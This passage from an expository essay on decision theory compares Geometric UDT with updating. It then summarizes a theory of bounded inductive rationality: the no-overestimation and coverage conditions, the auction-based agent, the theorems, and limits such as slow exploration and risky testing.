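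He also claimed that people can know Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are. That is true at most in comparison with updating, since the rule never leaves a hypothesis worse off than updating would. Compared with making only rainbows, the bargain loses 100 of a possible 200 if the rainbow hypothesis is correct and gains 90 if the puppy hypothesis is correct. One can prefer the bargain because it avoids the worst result, but the reader was right that maximising expected utility doesn't require it.

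A different reply was that the system had the wrong goal. Its designers could tell it to make its output match the values it observes, rather than to maximise those values across all worlds. This would restore learning in the example, but it works by preventing the system from having nosy values, so it doesn't help if the correct values are nosy.

### Following hypotheses that keep their promises

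Eventual Learning and Geometric UDT both require the agent to start with a prior over everything it might observe and to compare whole policies. A bounded agent can't generally do either. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard without these requirements.

Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it sees its options, chooses one, states an estimate of the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It has a list of hypotheses, each a procedure that recommends an option and promises a reward. This list might contain every program that runs within a certain time limit.

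The agent has to meet two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good evidence against it. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends. Over these tests, the hypothesis's total reward must fall short of its total promises by an amount that grows without limit.

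Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the conditions with bets on π. In each round the agent can take a known sum x, or a bet that pays 1 if a certain distant binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which may be impossible in practice. If nobody can predict such digits efficiently, it is sensible to take the bet when x is below 1/2 and to take x when it is above 1/2.

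One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly x. That promise is always accurate, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times and must almost always estimate at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. The agent receives 0.5 on average when it tests this hypothesis, so it can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

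The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least 1/2 or x, whichever is larger, and its average reward has to keep up with its estimates. Suppose x alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. Always taking x and always betting on the digit each earn 0.5 on average. To earn the required 0.6, the agent must bet when x is 0.3 and take x when it is 0.7. It learns to do this without assigning a probability to any digit.

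The conditions also give an answer in a case where logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. The first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose, and would then see that the one it was rejecting paid more. An agent that meets the conditions learns to choose the first option, because the second pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it.

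### What the theorems establish

The first theorem shows how to build such an agent. In every round, the hypotheses bid in an auction. Each bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth and therefore influence over the agent. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round, so it can eventually be tested again. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time.

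This agent needs only slightly more computing time than the slowest hypotheses on its list. According to the second theorem, the same amount isn't enough if the agent keeps facing real choices and doesn't always estimate the maximum reward. If it were enough, the list would include a hypothesis that ran the agent's own procedure, recommended a different option and promised a reward of 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it. The argument resembles Putnam's proof that any computable prior fails to learn some computable pattern.

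Two further theorems by Oesterheld and colleagues set lower limits on the agent's rewards. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees a certain amount in each round, its average reward will eventually be at least the average guarantee, so it can't keep losing money that it could safely have kept. If an option's rewards only look random to anyone with the agent's computing power, the lower limit is the average of those rewards.

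The fifth theorem shows that two such agents playing a game against each other can settle into a pattern arbitrarily close to any that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. This includes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each player would earn more by betraying the other, whatever the other did. But the theorem also allows bad patterns. In the game of Chicken described earlier, both drivers could swerve 96% of the time and crash the other 4%, because each would average 0.8, which is more than the 0 it can guarantee by always swerving.

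These results hold only in the limit. The agent could choose arbitrarily for a million rounds and still satisfy the conditions, and the theory cannot guide someone who will bet on a digit of π only once. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could determine, for every problem, the best way to use ten hours on a particular computer.

A good hypothesis can wait an extremely long time before the agent tries it. In one version of the auction, every hypothesis starts with no wealth, and hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose the tenth hypothesis on the list would reliably earn 0.9, but others keep bidding 0.6. Its allowances would take more than 10^25 rounds to add up to 0.6, so the agent would not try it before then. A different list or schedule could get it tried sooner, but someone has to choose them. The order of the list and the allowances therefore have some of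 the influence that a prior would have at the start, although good results can later overcome it.

The agent also does not plan ahead. It learns to choose whatever gives the most reward in the current round, ignoring the effects on later rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues note that in problems with a predictor, their agents usually agree with evidential decision theory, which recommends refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging. They have not shown that the agent's estimates become coherent, as a logical inductor's credences do in the limit.

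Testing can also be dangerous. Suppose a hypothesis keeps recommending an unfamiliar mushroom and promises a reward of 0.9, more than the agent expects from anything else. The agent can keep rejecting this advice only if it has repeatedly tried the mushroom with poor results. The theory can require this because the worst reward is 0 and there is always another round, but a real agent might not survive the first test.
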